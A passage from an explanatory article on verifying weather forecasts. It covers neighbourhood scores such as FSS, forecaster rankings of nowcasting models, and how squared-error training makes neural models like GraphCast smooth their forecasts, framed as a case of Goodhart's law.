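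Matching storms is difficult when a map contains dozens of small showers. Neighbourhood methods avoid this by comparing how much rain falls in an area, without identifying which shower is which. The fractions skill score (FSS) marks every cell where the rain exceeds a threshold. Around each cell $i$, it then calculates the fraction of marked cells in the forecast, $F_i$, and in the observations, $O_i$:

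$$\text{FSS}=1-\frac{\sum_i(F_i-O_i)^2}{\sum_i F_i^2+\sum_i O_i^2}$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is the worst possible.

Suppose a storm fills one cell on a line and the forecast puts it two cells away. With a neighbourhood one cell wide, the forecast and observed storms do not overlap, so the fractions skill score (FSS) is 0. With a neighbourhood three cells wide, each storm produces a fraction of 1/3 in three cells, and the two sets of cells share one. The other four cells each add 1/9 to the numerator, and the denominator contains six such terms, so the FSS is 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. With a neighbourhood five cells wide, the two sets share three cells, and the FSS is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

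| Neighbourhood width | Storm two cells away | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 0 | 0 |
| 3 cells | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 cells | 0.60 | 0 |
| 7 cells | 0.71 | 0 |

For a displacement of $d$ cells, the score is $1-d/n$ when the neighbourhood width $n$ is at least $d$. It reaches one half, a common benchmark for a useful forecast of a rare event, when the neighbourhood is twice as wide as the displacement. A blank forecast scores 0 at every width, because the numerator and denominator in the score's formula are then equal. Squared error ranks the blank forecast above the displaced one because of the double penalty.

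HiRA, the Met Office's High Resolution Assessment framework, compares a neighbourhood of forecast values with a single weather station, treating the values as a small ensemble. If three of the nine grid points around a station have heavy rain, the forecast counts as a one-in-three chance of heavy rain at the station. If heavy rain then falls there, the squared error of this probability is $(1/3-1)^2=0.44$, compared with 1 for a forecast with no heavy rain nearby. HiRA doesn't require a map of observations, so it is useful for quantities such as wind and temperature that stations measure only at scattered points.

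### How these measures can mislead

The FSS is not very sensitive to structure. In the ten-cell example, the observed storm exceeds 2.5 mm in cells 4, 5 and 6, and the broken-up forecast does so in cells 3, 5 and 7. With a neighbourhood five cells wide, this forecast scores 0.94 even though it splits one storm into three separate showers. The smoothed forecast exceeds 2.5 mm in exactly the right cells, so it scores a perfect 1 at that threshold, but it scores 0 at 6 mm.

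The FSS can also favour forecasting too many storms. Suppose a storm will hit one of four cells, each equally likely. At the grid scale, forecasting a storm in just one cell scores 0.25 on average, while forecasting a storm in all four always scores 0.40. Using the FSS as a training loss could therefore encourage a model to enlarge the area of an uncertain storm, whereas squared error encourages it to weaken the storm.

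Object-based measures depend on choices about thresholds, smoothing and minimum storm size. The average distance between matched storms excludes unmatched ones, so a model could lower it by missing the storms that are hardest to place. SAL cannot detect rotation about the centre of mass, so all three of its components can be zero even when a squall line runs north to south and the forecast shows it running east to west.

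Testing metrics on known kinds of error can reveal such blind spots. The few standard metrics in common use often cannot distinguish one type of error from another, so Lewandowski, Denby and Ross (2026), in *Deriving meaning from metrics*, use artificial rainfall maps to study how existing metrics respond to different errors. Their tool, ArtPrecip, generates these maps with controlled motion, onset and evolution.

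### What practising forecasters prefer

Forecasters can notice aspects of a forecast that a score does not measure, but their judgement can also be biased. Having them compare forecasts without knowing which model produced them removes one source of bias, their opinion of a particular model.

The best-known comparison concerns nowcasting, the prediction of rain over the next couple of hours. *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) introduced DGMR, a generative model developed at DeepMind with the Met Office. For the study, 56 Met Office meteorologists ranked forecasts from three methods by accuracy and value. Each assessed 20 cases, drawn from 2,126 episodes of medium or heavy rain in 2019, and saw the unlabelled forecasts next to radar images of the actual rain.

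The meteorologists compared DGMR with PySTEPS, which moves existing rain according to its estimated motion and adds random variations, and with a neural network that predicted probabilities at each location separately. They ranked DGMR first in 89% of the medium-rain cases and 90% of the heavy-rain cases.

The critical success index (CSI), a conventional score, gave a different result. It divides the number of hits (correctly forecast events) by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. DGMR and the location-by-location network both beat PySTEPS on this measure, but the location-by-location network's forecasts were blurred. After 90 minutes, they had only as much detail as radar data averaged over 16 km squares, although the original data had a 1 km grid.

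The study's preprint, *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (2021), quotes interviews with some of the meteorologists, who called the location-by-location network "too bland" and "blocky" but said it had "good spatial extent". They criticised PySTEPS for putting rain in the wrong place and making it much too intense. PySTEPS had a realistic power spectrum but still ranked low, which suggests that the meteorologists wanted more than fine detail.

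DGMR was trained against two networks that learned to distinguish real radar images from generated ones. Its loss also included a term that penalised errors in the average forecast at each grid cell. Without that term, DGMR was only about as accurate as a forecast in which the rain stays where it is. A pixel-wise error therefore still helped to place the rain, even in a model designed to avoid blur.

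Two years later, *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of test for a model that combines a generative network with a physical rule for how rain moves. Sixty-two meteorologists from across China each judged 15 extreme cases. They ranked NowcastNet first in 71% of cases, against competitors including PySTEPS and DGMR. In the published examples, DGMR's forecasts kept small-scale detail, but the storms were in the wrong place and faded too quickly.

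In both studies, the developers of the winning model organised the comparison, and the meteorologists could see the outcome when they judged past cases. The rankings are good evidence of what experts value in a forecast map, but weaker evidence about warnings issued under pressure. They also cannot isolate the effect of the training loss, because the models differed in many other ways.

Forecasters may tolerate more smoothing on a continental map a week ahead. In *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*, Harrison, Supinie and colleagues (2025) reported ratings from NOAA's 2025 Hazardous Weather Testbed, an annual experiment in severe-weather forecasting. The participants were operational forecasters and research meteorologists, according to NASA GMAO's *GEOS-2km During the 2025 NOAA-HWT Spring Forecast Experiment* (2025). They rated deterministic forecasts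 for about seven days ahead without knowing which model had produced them.

Among the models that started from NOAA's analysis, participants rated every neural model except Microsoft's Aurora above GFS, NOAA's physics-based global model. Among those that started from ECMWF's analysis, they rated AIFS highest and most of the others close to ECMWF's physics-based model. They found Aurora much smoother than the rest, with very weak winds. The highly rated models included GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which both lose fine-scale power as lead time grows. When participants judged the large-scale pattern a week ahead, that loss apparently mattered less than the pattern's accuracy, although Aurora's ratings suggest that forecasters mark down heavier smoothing.

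### What neural models keep and lose

A forecast can get a storm's position right but its intensity wrong, as happened with Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. Ben-Bouallègue recounts that neural models captured the storm's track well but generally underestimated its maximum winds. Some also poorly represented the processes that strengthened it. A track score alone would have missed the underestimated winds, the error most relevant to wind damage.

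Rainfall forecasts for South Korea show a similar result. Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026) reports that South Korean researchers used 549 rain gauges to compare GraphCast with WRF, a physics-based regional model, on ten very wet days in the summer of 2020. GraphCast's rainfall pattern had a median correlation of about 0.54 with the gauges, compared with 0.46 for WRF on a grid of similar spacing. But on eight of the ten days, GraphCast missed observed peaks of more than 100 mm in 24 hours.

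Part of the missing rain fell where mountains force moist air upwards. Gauges in the Sobaek Mountains recorded about 20 mm more rain per day than those in a comparison region. The difference was about 8 mm in GraphCast and about 14 mm in WRF on its 27 km grid. The two models carried nearly the same amount of moisture towards the region, but GraphCast had weaker upward motion over the mountains.

Smoothing is only one possible explanation for the low peaks. GraphCast was trained on ERA5's imperfect rainfall, with a loss that gave precipitation very little weight. The WRF runs started earlier, and their rainfall excess is an average over 27 versions of the model's physics. The comparison shows that a forecast can have a good spatial pattern and poor peaks, but not how much the squared-error loss contributed.

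*HRRRCast* (Abdi, Jankov and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled comparison, between a deterministic version and a diffusion version of the same basic neural network. NOAA researchers trained the network to imitate the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), the physics-based model that NOAA uses for thunderstorms over the contiguous United States. They evaluated the storm forecasts using radar reflectivity, which measures the strength of the echo from rain and hail in decibels (dBZ). A threshold of 20 dBZ corresponds to light rain, and 40 dBZ to more intense storms.

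The deterministic version had a lower RMSE than a ten-member diffusion ensemble for most variables, but its forecasts were visibly blurred and had a lower FSS for reflectivity, particularly at high thresholds. The blur hurt forecasts of precipitation and vertical motion most, while the model performed well for smoother quantities such as temperature.

Both versions minimised squared error. During training, the diffusion version received a future weather map with random noise added and learned to recover the clean map. When the noise is strong, many different maps could lie behind it, and their smooth average has the lowest expected squared error. When the noise is weak, few maps fit the visible pattern, so the best estimate is sharp. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over 30 to 50 steps, gradually narrowing the possibilities to one future. Squared error therefore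 produces a smooth forecast when the network has to give a single estimate directly from the starting state, but it need not do so when the forecast is built up in steps.

### Storm placement and storm structure in HRRRCast

*Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, October 2026) evaluated a larger version of the diffusion model, trained on almost nine years of data at HRRR's full 3 km resolution, compared with three years at 6 km for the original. It also receives GFS forecasts, which supply the large-scale weather. The loss was again squared error, with weights up to three times normal for unusually strong reflectivity and heavy hourly rain. In tests on the 6 km model, this weighting improved the FSS. A maximum weight of five, however, made the distribution of reflectivity less realistic.

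Carpenter and colleagues compared HRRRCast and HRRR with radar observations. For storms above 40 dBZ, they measured the displacement of the centre of mass, the distance between matched storms, and the shift that best aligned the complete reflectivity maps. HRRRCast generally had smaller errors on all three. Missed storms could have reduced the matched-storm distance, but they are less likely to explain the smaller errors for the complete maps. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that models of this kind can place storms competitively up to 48 hours ahead.

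Structure was less accurate. The researchers measured fragmentation by dividing the average size of observed storms by the average size of forecast storms. A value above 1 means the forecast storms are too small, and a value below 1 means they are too large or have merged.

| Measure at 40 dBZ | HRRRCast, 3 km | HRRR | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation, storms of at least 144 km² | often 1.3–2.0 | about 0.65–0.75 | 1 |
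| Fragmentation, storms of at least 576 km² | about 1.0–1.4 | about 0.65–0.75 | 1 |

With the smaller size limit, HRRRCast's average storm was often only 50–77% as large as the average storm on radar. HRRR's storms were about a third to a half too large, so the physics-based model is an imperfect standard for structure too. The overlap between matched storms (the area they shared divided by the total area they covered) was mostly between 0.15 and 0.20, and was generally somewhat lower for HRRRCast than for HRRR.

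How serious the problem appears depends on the measure. At 40 dBZ, single HRRRCast forecasts had about the same FSS as HRRR with a 6 km neighbourhood, and clearly higher scores with neighbourhoods of 30 and 90 km. A forecast could get these scores even if it broke storms up, because a wide neighbourhood hardly distinguishes one large storm from several fragments. An older-style 6 km version of HRRRCast had a lower FSS than the 3 km version but came closer to the observed storm sizes.

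Fragmentation is also different from the blur that averaging produces, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest several possible causes for it. HRRRCast moves forward in steps of an hour or more, whereas HRRR recalculates the atmosphere every few seconds and can simulate a storm as it reorganises. HRRRCast was also trained on HRRR analyses, which contain HRRR's smoothing and errors. When the researchers used HRRRCast to produce forecasts at 15-minute intervals, storms moved smoothly, but in the example they show, the rain areas were too broad and connected.

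The measurements support the conclusion that this system predicts the positions of storms better than their structure. They do not establish the researchers' broader claim that the loss of storm structure beyond about 12 hours is a fundamental limitation of current neural models. The researchers have not yet trained the system on ten-minute data, which would test their main explanation. The results do show that replacing a single smooth forecast with diffusion samples does not guarantee realistic storms.

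### Why position can survive averaging

For models that give a single forecast trained on squared error, there is a mathematical reason to expect better placement than intensity. The centre of mass of a rainfall map is

$$c=\frac{\sum_i x_i r_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the position of cell $i$ and $r_i$ its rainfall. If every possible future has the same total rainfall, the denominator is fixed, and averaging the maps also averages their centres. The conditional mean then puts the centre at the average of the possible positions, which is the point with the lowest expected squared distance from the real centre.

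Averaging does not preserve the peak, however. The highest value on an average map can never exceed the average of the individual maps' peaks, and it is lower whenever those peaks fall in different places. Suppose the storm with 4, 8 and 4 mm of rain is equally likely to be centred on cell 4, 5 or 6. The average map has 1.3, 4, 5.3, 4 and 1.3 mm in cells 3 to 7. Its total is still 16 mm and its centre is still cell 5, but its peak is a third lower and the rain covers five cells instead of three.

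This advantage for position weakens when the possible tracks lie far apart. If a cyclone will pass either east or west of an island, the average map shows a weakened cyclone on each side, and its centre of mass is over the island, where neither track goes.

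## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

Squared error is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the thing they want. They can calculate it from weather records, but nobody has a formula for everything that makes a forecast good. Goodhart's law describes how proxies fail when people optimise them hard, and it fits part of what happened to RMSE. Neural models lowered their errors partly by removing variability, which made RMSE a less reliable guide to quality. But tests that account for smoothing suggest that much of GraphCast's advantage was real, and squared error is still the right score for anyone who wants a forecast of the average outcome.

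### Four ways a proxy can fail

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, which is that a measure stops being reliable once people adopt it as a target.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect more narrowly. It occurs when optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. They describe four variants:

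- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the best score also selects for luck. If a weather service tests 50 versions of a model on one winter and keeps the winner, that version will probably do a little worse the next winter.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design limit, for example, so its readings stop tracking wind damage.
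- Causal: someone acts on the system and changes the link between proxy and goal. A company that builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind itself.
- Adversarial: people with different goals exploit the proxy. In the well-known story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

### The argument against RMSE

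The argument that RMSE has become a victim of Goodhart's law rests on three premises:

- Physics-based models have realistic variability, so among them a lower RMSE was a usable sign of a better forecast.
- A network trained on squared error can lower its RMSE by removing variability.
- Removing variability makes a forecast worse for the people who use it.

If all three are true, a lower RMSE is no longer enough to show that a forecast is better.

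In the formula for optimal smoothing, a forecast of relative strength $s$ and correlation $\rho$ has a squared error of $s^2+1-2s\rho$. Ranking models by RMSE therefore gives the same order as ranking them by correlation if every model has $s=1$, but the order can change if $s$ varies. For example, a full-strength forecast with a correlation of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.80, while a half-strength forecast with a correlation of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.75. The half-strength forecast has the lower RMSE even though it follows the weather less closely.

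### Why RMSE worked for physics-based models

*Learning to Advect* (2026), which introduces a neural model called PARADIS, measures the difference in variability between the two kinds of model. It reports that HRES has an amplitude ratio of about 1 at all scales, while PARADIS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather come close to the lower ratio that minimises squared error.

Physical equations are only part of the reason RMSE remained useful for physics-based models. Their developers also chose not to exploit its weakness, although they had known for decades that smoothing a forecast would improve its score. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* that these developers usually try to keep single forecasts sharp. They choose numerical methods that add little artificial smoothing, and they check that extreme storms have realistic winds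 and rain.

RMSE was always an imperfect guide to forecast quality, since finer grids often increased it while making storms more realistic. It is most reliable for comparing models with similar resolution and variability.

### Lower error from blur alone

Blurring a forecast adds no information about the weather, so it can test whether smoothing lowers RMSE without any gain in skill. In *A Machine Learning Outlook*, Agrawal, Carver and colleagues (2023) trained a network to correct forecasts from GFS, NOAA's physics-based model. For comparison, they also applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values.

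Their example was a five-day forecast for Storm Darcy, which brought snow and high winds to north-western Europe in February 2021. The network reduced the RMSE for total water vapour above each point by 0.28 kg/m², and the blur reduced it by 0.1 kg/m². On a blurriness scale where 0 matches the analysis and 1 corresponds to a standard blur of it, GFS scored 0.03, the network 0.58 and the blurred forecast 0.88. Smoothing alone can therefore lower RMSE, though one storm is not enough to establish how much of a typical improvement comes from smoothing.

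### Blurring both models

Lam and colleagues knew that GraphCast's smoothness might give it an unfair advantage over HRES, so they blurred both models' forecasts. For each variable, level and lead time, they multiplied the forecast's waves at each scale by the factor that minimised squared error. They chose the factors using forecasts from 2017 and tested them on forecasts from 2018.

In the example above, this procedure would reduce the error of the full-strength forecast from 0.80 to 0.64. The half-strength forecast already has the optimal strength, so its error would stay at 0.75 and the ranking would reverse. With the real models, the ranking rarely changed. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's share of wins over HRES fell from 90.3% to 88.0% of the 1,380 combinations, a net loss of about 32 wins. HRES generally needed more blurring than GraphCast, and the gap in RMSE narrowed.

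They also applied the filters to versions of GraphCast trained on rollouts of different lengths. Even after optimal blurring, the versions trained on longer rollouts had lower errors at long lead times, so they had learned something besides how much to smooth.

The test is limited because each filter smooths all locations and weather situations equally. It blurs predictable detail over mountains as much as unpredictable detail elsewhere, which makes it less effective for two-metre temperature. Unlike the fixed filters applied to HRES, a neural network can learn to smooth more when the weather is uncertain. Averaging the members of a physics-based ensemble has the same effect, because their forecasts are similar where the weather is predictable and differ where it is not. Lam and colleagues left a comparison with the ensemble mean for future work, so the 88.0% figure may overstate GraphCast's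 advantage over the best average forecast that physics-based models could provide.

Few benchmarks include even this correction. Subich and colleagues warn that simpler comparisons, such as those in WeatherBench 2, may not distinguish better smoothing from better forecasting, even when they use a coarser grid.

### Turning single forecasts into ensembles

Brenowitz and colleagues instead compared models using lagged ensembles, which combine forecasts that start at different times but predict the same moment. Each ensemble had nine members, started 12 hours apart, from two days before to two days after a central time. The later members use information that a real forecaster would not yet have, so the method is suitable only for testing. But it needs only an archive of deterministic forecasts, has no settings to tune and works the same way for every model.

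Averaging the members smooths every model's forecast, which removes much of the advantage of a model that was already smooth. That advantage can be large. Leith calculated in 1974 that the RMSE of a perfect single forecast eventually levels off at $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a perfect ensemble mean. The formula for optimal smoothing gives the same ratio, because a full-strength forecast has twice the squared error of the long-term average once the correlation has fallen to zero.

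Brenowitz and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES with ERA5 for January to October 2018. Both neural models' single forecasts had a lower RMSE than those of HRES, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. When the researchers combined each model's forecasts into a lagged ensemble, the three models were virtually tied on CRPS and on the RMSE of the ensemble mean. Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for the height of the 500-hectopascal level at many lead times.

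To find out why, they trained versions of another network, the spherical Fourier neural operator (SFNO), on rollouts of 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 six-hour steps. For temperature at 850 hectopascals, longer rollouts greatly reduced the RMSE of single forecasts. CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean improved much less, and the spread between members fell with each increase in rollout length. An ensemble with too little spread underestimates the chance of unusual weather. The versions with longer rollouts had also trained for longer, so rollout length was not the only difference. In a separate test, SFNOs that worked internally on a finer grid had more spread, so architecture matters as well as the loss.

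A near tie is compatible with GraphCast winning 88.0% of comparisons after blurring, because that percentage counts narrow and large wins equally, and GraphCast could win most comparisons while being only slightly better. A lagged ensemble also gives HRES more flexible averaging than a fixed filter does, and CRPS penalises GraphCast for its low spread. Both tests indicate that RMSE exaggerated GraphCast's advantage, but neither suggests that smoothing explains all of that advantage.

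### Information error and noise error

Another way to separate skill from smoothing is to split the error. Bonavita and Geer (2025, journal version 2026) developed such a split at ECMWF in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, building on earlier work by Feng and colleagues. They subtract the normal climate from both the forecast and the truth to get two maps of anomalies, then divide the forecast anomaly into a part that matches the pattern of the true anomaly and a part unrelated to it.

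Information error is the difference in strength between the matching part and the true anomaly. Noise error is the strength of the unrelated part. The two parts are at right angles in the geometrical sense, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\text{RMSE}^2=\text{IE}^2+\text{NE}^2$$

When the true anomaly has a strength of 1, the information error is $|1-s\rho|$ and the noise error is $s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The table applies these formulas to the earlier example.

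| Forecast | Correlation | Strength | Squared error | Information error | Noise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Same forecast, optimally damped | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Less accurate forecast, damped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Damping the first forecast lowers its squared error because the noise falls by more than enough to make up for the lost signal.

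Bonavita and Geer compared GraphCast with ECMWF's operational forecasts from March 2024 to February 2025. At the 500-hectopascal level, GraphCast's advantage held when measured by information error, and was worth about 12 hours of lead time. For two-metre temperature, surface wind and sea-level pressure, ECMWF's forecasts had an information error similar to or lower than GraphCast's. A significant part of GraphCast's RMSE advantage for these variables therefore came from its lower activity, meaning less overall variability in its forecasts.

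This result seems to conflict with Subich and colleagues' finding that GraphCast hardly smooths two-metre temperature. Subtracting the normal climate probably explains the difference, because it removes the fixed pattern due to mountains and valleys and leaves the day-to-day variations, which are harder to predict.

The split also helps in developing physics-based models. When ECMWF reduced artificial mixing in the stratosphere, wind RMSE rose in some regions, but almost all of the increase was noise from more realistic variability. A change to the model's time-stepping lowered RMSE in the stratosphere but increased information error in some places. Adding data from a satellite instrument reduced both kinds of error, as a real improvement should.

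However, rescaling a forecast can change its information error, even though Bonavita and Geer treat this error as a measure of the forecast's ability to distinguish between outcomes, which post-processing cannot improve. The first two rows of the table describe the same forecast at different strengths, so multiplication can turn one into the other. Exaggerating the forecast to 1.67 times the real strength would reduce its information error to zero but raise its squared error to 1.78. GraphCast's surface results therefore show that low activity helped its RMSE, but they do not prove that its forecasts contain less information than ECMWF's.

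The same caution applies to ensemble means. At ten days, the ECMWF ensemble mean had an anomaly correlation above 0.7 for northern-hemisphere 500-hectopascal height, compared with about 0.6 for the control forecast, which starts from the unperturbed analysis. The ensemble mean's matching part was about 12% weaker. Bonavita and Geer found that the ensemble mean had the same information error as the perturbed members, which follows almost directly from the definition because the matching part of an average is the average of the matching parts. This finding does not cancel the benefit of the higher correlation.

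### Accuracy against activity

ECMWF also uses a simpler check that plots a model's accuracy against its activity. *Accuracy versus activity* (Ben Bouallègue, December 2024) reported that all the neural models on ECMWF's public charts were less active than the analysis but tended to have better anomaly correlations than the physics-based control forecast. FuXi, a model from Fudan University, resembled an ensemble mean after day five. ECMWF removed it from the charts because users gain little from another version of the ensemble mean. ECMWF's own model, AIFS, had a substantial gain in accuracy, and its activity did not drift with lead time.

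Using anomaly correlation instead of RMSE does not solve the problem. Shrinking every anomaly in a forecast by the same factor leaves its correlation unchanged, but removing only the unpredictable scales raises it. Suppose a forecast has equal variance at two scales, with a coherence of 0.9 at the large scale and 0.1 at the small one. Its overall correlation is 0.50. Deleting the small scale increases the correlation to 0.64, although the forecast then contains less detail.

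The German weather service is studying this trade-off scale by scale. In *Scale-dependent analysis of the accuracy–activity trade-off in AI weather forecasts* (2026), Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues ask whether neural and physics-based models differ systematically, and how much the results depend on how similar the training loss is to the score. In *Leveraging scale dependent accuracy measures for a fair comparison* (2026), they calculate information error and noise error separately at each scale, which could show whether a model lacks real signal or has only dropped unpredictable detail. They describe the first results as promising but have not yet given figures.

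### The defence of squared error

Removing variability may not make a forecast worse. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a single-valued forecast cannot be called "the best" until someone specifies which summary of the probability distribution it should represent, such as the mean or median. A scoring function is consistent for a summary if forecasting that summary always minimises the expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean, so a network that returns a smooth average is giving the correct forecast under that loss.

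Gneiting uses a simulation to show what happens when the score does not match the question forecasters are asked. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The statistician knows how the price behaves and forecasts its true mean each day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
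|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error and the optimist wins on relative error, although neither knows anything about the day's price. The statistician loses because forecasting the mean doesn't minimise either expected error. A fourth forecaster, who knows the score in advance and forecasts the summary statistic that minimises it, beats all three, with 0.86 on absolute error and 0.75 on relative error.

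By this reasoning, RMSE comparisons were unfair to HRES, because RMSE favours a forecast of the mean and HRES produced one realistic state of the atmosphere. Meteorologists had long used squared error without stating that they wanted a mean. Gneiting counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that evaluated forecasts with an average score, and 58 of them used squared error.

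The theory also rules out some easy repairs. Under mild conditions, a score is consistent for the mean only if it has the form

$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)$$

where $x$ is the forecast, $y$ the outcome and $\phi$ a convex function, one that curves upwards. Choosing $\phi(x)=x^2$ gives squared error. Other choices change how much each mistake costs, but the best forecast is still the mean, so replacing squared error with another score from this family would not remove the blur.

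Asking for the most likely value does not help either. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists the mode among the summaries that have no strictly consistent score. A score that compares one map with one outcome also cannot make a random draw from the possible futures the uniquely best answer. The expected score of a random draw is the average of the expected scores of the maps it might produce, so at least one fixed map must score at least as well. Rewarding a full range of realistic futures requires a score for probabilities or ensembles.

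For some purposes, the mean is what people need. If a gas supplier's costs rise in proportion to demand, and demand falls linearly as temperature rises, the mean temperature gives the correct expected cost. The mean rainfall at each point also adds up to the mean total entering a reservoir. But the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed. If speeds of 4 and 12 metres per second are equally likely, a calculation from the mean of 8 underestimates the average power by 43%. The mean can also be a poor guide to whether a wind or rainfall threshold will be crossed.

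### What kind of Goodhart effect this is

According to Gneiting's theory, the problem is the choice of target. Squared error still measures what it always did, but a forecast with low squared error no longer necessarily has the other qualities forecasters had come to expect.

Extremal Goodhart is the closest match. Variability was roughly constant among physics-based models, so a score that didn't measure it could still rank them sensibly. Training on squared error then produced models with variability outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, where a simplified measure works in familiar cases but fails when optimisation moves beyond them. The distinction from causal Goodhart is unclear, because training directly changes a network's variability instead of selecting among existing models.

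The other two variants explain less. Garg and colleagues found the same smoothing in seven different network designs, which random luck would not produce. Adversarial Goodhart would require someone to exploit the score for another purpose, as a developer would by lengthening training rollouts only to climb a ranking. But the smoothing arises without any such intention, and Lam and colleagues published a test of their own model's advantage.

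This case was unusually easy to anticipate. Meteorologists understood the weakness of pixel-wise losses decades before anyone trained a network on them, and a short formula gives the amount of smoothing to expect. By contrast, *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

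How much harm the optimisation does depends on the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law from a strong form, in which the highest values of the measure go with worse results. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a way to check for harm by increasing the optimisation pressure and measuring how far performance on the true goal falls from its peak. In the SFNO experiment, longer rollouts can stand in for greater pressure. As the rollouts lengthened, CRPS for temperature at 850 hectopascals continued to improve slightly, so there was no harm if the goal is a low CRPS, but each increase in length made the ensemble's spread less realistic.

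Not every shortcoming of RMSE is a Goodhart effect. Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025) found in *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* that AIFS Single had a lower average RMSE than ECMWF's physics-based model for two-metre temperature in summer 2025. The advantage was uneven, however, and in the northern mid-latitudes, for example, it was more widespread over flat land. An average over a large region can hide such differences whether or not anyone has trained a model to minimise it.

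The practical lesson of Goodhart's law here is that a score loses some of its value as an independent test once developers use it as a loss. The World Meteorological Organization's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports that more than 200 experts discussed this at a workshop in October 2025. They noted that training on some scores makes forecasts too smooth, while training on others makes them predict too much rain. After the workshop, researchers planned a joint comparison of neural and physics-based models on a shared global dataset, with checks of physical consistency, extreme events and tropical cyclones alongside the basic scores.

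## Losses that preserve detail at every scale

Squared error is lowest when the amplitude of a forecast's waves at each scale, as a fraction of the true amplitude, equals their coherence with the truth. The adjusted mean squared error (AMSE), which researchers at Canada's environment ministry published in 2025, changes the formula so full-strength waves score best, even where the model predicts their positions poorly. Fine-tuning GraphCast with AMSE gave it much finer detail and stronger cyclones, using a small fraction of the computation needed to train a model from scratch. Met Office researchers have since extended the idea to wavelets, which describe both the location and size of detail. These losses restore much of the missing detail, but they don't enable a model to place unpredictable detail correctly.

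### Early spectral losses

A Fourier transform expresses a map as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Computing the loss on the transformed maps does not by itself prevent blur. *MambaRain* (2026), which introduces a model that forecasts rain up to three hours ahead, adds a "spectral loss" equal to the squared difference between the Fourier coefficients of the forecast and the truth. By Parseval's theorem, this is the ordinary squared error multiplied by a constant, so the same smooth forecast minimises both.

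Yan, Foo and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss*, had already pointed out this equivalence. They replaced squared error with two separate losses:

$$\text{FAL}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum\left(|F|-|\hat F|\right)^2,\qquad \text{FCL}=1-\frac{\sum \text{Re}(F\hat F^*)}{\sqrt{\sum|F|^2\,\sum|\hat F|^2}}$$

Here $F$ and $\hat F$ are the Fourier coefficients of the true and forecast maps, which have $M\times N$ cells. The amplitude loss (FAL) ignores phase, so shifting all the rain sideways doesn't change it, and a model trained on it alone could forecast sharp rain in the wrong place. The correlation loss (FCL) restores information about position. Training used FCL alone at first, then one of the two losses chosen at random for each update, with FAL increasingly likely.

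Yan and colleagues compared this combination with squared error for three network designs on each of three radar datasets. The fractions skill score (FSS) improved in seven of the nine comparisons, but the pixel-wise mean absolute error rose in eight, by 6.4% in one example. The critical success index improved in all nine when the researchers pooled the rain over blocks of cells, but at the original resolution it fell for all three networks on the French dataset. The sharper forecasts therefore did best on scores that penalise small displacements only lightly.

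NeuralGCM, a Google model from 2023, combines a physics-based solver for large-scale flow with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, trained its deterministic version on a sum of three losses. The first was a squared error that filtered out more of the fine scales as lead time increased, so it did not penalise the model twice for misplacing unpredictable fine detail. The second compared the power spectra of forecast and truth, and the third penalised average bias.

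The forecasts were sharper than those of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, despite a coarser grid, but blurrier than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. Subich and colleagues note that the physical solver should generate fine detail by itself, so it is unclear how much the losses contributed. Developers who combine several losses must also choose cutoff scales and weights.

### How AMSE separates strength from pattern

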